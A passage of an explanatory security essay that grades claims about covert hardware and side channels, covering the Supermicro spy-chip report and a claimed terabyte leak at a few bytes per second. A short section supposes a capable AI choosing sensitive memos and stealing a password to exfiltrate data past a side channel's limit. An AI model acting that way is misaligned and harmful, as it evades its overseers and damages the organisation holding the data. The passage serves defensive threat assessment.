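The complete malware gets the grade "within the limits but never demonstrated." It broke no physical limit, and a well-funded team might have been able to build something similar.

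### Spy chips on server boards

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had secretly added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, a Californian company. The story often comes up in arguments about what hidden hardware can do, and the same method works for judging it, although spy chips aren't side channels because someone adds them on purpose.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the chips let spies alter a server's operating system and take control of the server remotely (Fortune, 2018). The servers had supposedly reached Apple, Amazon and more than two dozen other companies. Amazon called the report "untrue" the same day, according to another Fortune article (2018). Two weeks later Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said Bloomberg should retract the report (Fleishman, 2018, *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story*).

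Krebs on Security (2018) found no corroborating account in the first days, but explained why supply-chain tampering is so hard to detect or verify. Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) called the story plausible but probably not real. Schneier argued that a photograph of a malicious chip would have appeared if someone had put them on motherboards in large numbers, and that spies had easier and less obvious ways to tamper with equipment. iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018) reports that in December an outside audit of old and new Supermicro boards found no malicious chips.

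Building such a chip is certainly possible. That same December, the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant of roughly this kind on a Supermicro board. But he demonstrated it only under easier conditions, since he had the board on a workbench and didn't have to get the implant past a factory, Supermicro's inspectors and Amazon's security staff.

Whether it happened is a separate question. *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), a longer account by the same journalists published in February 2021, described three incidents. In 2010 the US Defense Department found servers sending data to China because of code hidden in their startup chips. In 2014 hackers got into Intel's network through a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015 the FBI warned companies about an extra chip on one manufacturer's boards.

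Only the third incident involves a spy chip. The other two could both be true without the 2018 story being true, although they would show that someone was interested in Supermicro. The distinction is easy to miss. In its summary of the new article, Data Center Dynamics attributed the 2010 incident to "secret chips" on the motherboards instead of secret code in ordinary chips.

The follow-up had better sources. Bloomberg quoted several people in the technology industry who said the FBI had briefed them. That is stronger evidence than anonymous testimony, but even if they reported the briefings accurately, the briefings could have been mistaken or about something else. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced. Supermicro (2021) rejected the article and quoted the National Security Agency as saying that it "cannot confirm" the incident or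 the response to it.

In a passage that OSnews quotes, Bloomberg attributed the lack of public evidence to American intelligence officials keeping the discoveries largely secret. That could explain why officials said nothing. It explains less well why Amazon and Apple denied the story so firmly, since a large public company that can't discuss something would normally decline to comment. It also doesn't explain why no board has turned up. Suppose 30 companies had such boards, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of letting a photograph or a board reach the public. The chance that nothing would emerge would then be about 4 per cent. It would be much higher if an effective secrecy order covered all the companies.

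In May 2023, Daring Fireball (2023), a technology site that had attacked Bloomberg's 2018 report from the start, noted that nobody had found a rogue chip and that Bloomberg still had not retracted the report. A reasonable estimate of the probability that the report was right about the chips at Apple and Amazon is below 5 per cent. The probability that some intelligence agency has tampered with somebody's hardware is close to 100 per cent, since a leaked document published in 2014 included photographs of NSA staff opening a parcel of network equipment to plant a device in it before delivery.

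### A terabyte at a few bytes a second

The last claim is that a very capable AI could copy a terabyte of data through a leak of a few bytes a second. The claim doesn't include a deadline, so we assume a month. At TONTOU's rate of 5.47 bytes a second, the leak would carry about 14 megabytes in that time, so the limits exclude the claim.

An AI could compress the data first, but getting a terabyte into 14 megabytes means shrinking it by a factor of 70,000. That might be possible for a terabyte of nearly identical log files, but not for a neural network's weights unless nearly all of their information is redundant. Lossless compression usually shrinks weights by well under half.

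Intelligence would help far more in choosing what to send. Fourteen megabytes holds more than two million words of plain text, enough for a company's most sensitive memos and every password on its network. An AI that understood what it was reading could pick those out, and one of the passwords might let it download the terabyte normally.

People who expect a lot from superintelligence might say that such limits only reflect our own ignorance. An essay by Scott Alexander on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) explains their view with a chimp that feels safe from humans in a tree because it can't imagine arrows, ladders or helicopters. The chimp is wrong to think that nobody can reach it, but it would be right to think that no human can jump ten metres into the air, and a ladder doesn't change that. Similarly, downloading the terabyte with a stolen password gets around the side channel's limit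 without changing it. The download is a serious threat, but it needs its own grade, based on what the password opens and who is watching the network.

"The AI would get the data out somehow" is too vague to grade at all.

### The verdicts and what would change them

| Claim | Grade | Rough probability | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key from a random device's power light | Demonstrated only under easier conditions | 0.7% per device, using published methods | A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen devices, or a success against software without a timing flaw |
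| An unknown text from a fully overwritten modern hard disk | Within the limits but never demonstrated | Below 1% | A laboratory that reads back a text which somebody else wrote and then overwrote |
| badBIOS | Within the limits but never demonstrated | 1–2% that it existed as described | An infected firmware chip that several teams could examine |
| Spy chips on Supermicro boards | Demonstrated only under easier conditions | Below 5% that the 2018 report was right about Apple and Amazon | A board with the chip on it and a record of where it came from |
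| A terabyte in a month at 5.47 bytes a second | Excluded by the limits | Close to zero, unless the data is almost entirely repetition | A faster leak or thousands of machines, either of which makes it a different claim |

The third and fourth probabilities are about past events, so a new experiment would barely affect them. If someone built a working copy of badBIOS tomorrow, the grade would change to "demonstrated", but that wouldn't be much evidence that Ruiu's computers had it in 2010.

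### How verdicts go wrong

#### Adding up plausible parts

The badBIOS story is true only if every part of it is true, so the chances of the parts multiply. If a story has six parts and each has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the whole story has a 26 per cent chance. Yet each part of badBIOS that turned out to be realistic made the whole story feel more likely.

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's parts can also make the story look too unlikely. A team that could infect a Mac's firmware could probably infect a PC's as well, so the second part should get a high probability once the first is granted. But precedents for the separate parts, often from different teams and machines, are not evidence that somebody put them all together.

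#### Changing the claim after an objection

Revising a claim is fine, and Gutmann did so openly when drives changed. But it is a mistake to defend the new claim and then go back to using the old one. For example, someone might answer doubts about spy chips by citing hidden code in startup chips, which is an easier claim to defend. If they then repeat that Apple had spy chips in its servers, they still haven't answered the doubts about that claim.

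A simple precaution is to write the claim down before discussing it. If someone later changes the claim, the new version gets its own grade and the old grade stays the same.

#### Treating one laboratory success as general

Later accounts exaggerated two photographs, showing fourteen overwritten bits in total, into an ability to read whole disks. Feenberg found that later articles repeated the claim about intelligence agencies but cited only Gutmann, who gave no source for it, so these articles add no evidence for the claim.

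Which result someone quotes also matters. At the 92 per cent that Wright and colleagues measured on a pristine drive, about half of all letters would be correct, and a good language model could probably reconstruct much of a page. At 56 per cent, the figure for a used drive, it couldn't. Quoting only the first figure would mislead anyone disposing of a used drive, even though the measurement is real.

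Forensics Wiki describes a 2005 finding that individual modern drives vary a great deal, which makes it much harder to develop one recovery method that works on many of them.

#### Treating silence as proof of safety

The audit of Supermicro's boards is good evidence against implanted chips on a large share of them, but weaker evidence against a few chips aimed at a few customers. If auditors inspect 300 boards chosen at random and find nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of boards have the chip. Among 100,000 boards, nearly 1,000 could still have it. The auditors might also miss a chip made to look like an ordinary component.

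How strongly a lack of news counts against a claim depends on whether people who knew would have spoken up. A malicious chip stays in the customer's hands, and anyone who found one could become famous, so years without anyone producing one count heavily against the story. A spy agency that could read overwritten disks could do so in secret, so for that claim the measurements are better evidence than the lack of news.

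### Planning for an attack without believing in it

A precaution can be worth taking even if the defender thinks an attack is unlikely. Suppose destroying an old disk costs $20, and a leak of its contents would cost $10 million. Destroying the disk pays for itself if it prevents a leak in two cases out of a million. The owner can be 99.9 per cent sure that nobody can read an overwritten disk and still sensibly destroy it.

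In the NBER reply, Feenberg attributes the military's habit of destroying disks to the difficulty of checking that they were fully overwritten. A technician may overwrite one part of a disk and miss the rest, and a supervisor can't easily tell. Smashing the disk with a sledgehammer is easy to do and check, and hard to get wrong. So the habit isn't necessarily evidence that spies can read overwritten disks, though some people take it that way.

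An accusation needs a much higher probability than a precaution does. A 5 per cent chance that a supplier's boards contain spy chips is enough to justify inspecting some of them, but nowhere near enough to justify announcing that they do. Supermicro's shares fell from $21.50 to $11.65 after Bloomberg's report, according to Daring Fireball. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2021) argues that supply-chain attacks in general had been a serious problem for years, and a company can prepare for them without deciding whether Bloomberg was right.

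Planning for an undemonstrated attack makes most sense when the damage would be permanent or the defender couldn't fix the system later. The buyer of a million smart cards whose firmware can't be updated should worry about attacks that may appear in ten years. The owner of a web server can reasonably wait until some of those attacks are demonstrated, because a patch takes an afternoon. An AI company can't take back a stolen model, so it has good reason to prepare for leaks that nobody has demonstrated on its hardware.

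Precautions can also do harm. Overwriting a 20-terabyte disk once at 250 megabytes a second takes about 22 hours, and 35 passes would take more than a month. Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar warn that the time needed for repeated wiping has led many organisations not to wipe their disks at all. Repeated wiping is meant to protect against a microscope that probably can't read an overwritten disk, but anyone can read an unwiped disk by plugging it in.

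The best precautions work whichever attack turns out to be real. If the owner encrypts a disk from the first day and keeps the only key on a separate device, destroying that key makes the whole disk unreadable as long as no one breaks the cipher. Even a microscope that recovered every overwritten bit would then yield only encrypted data.
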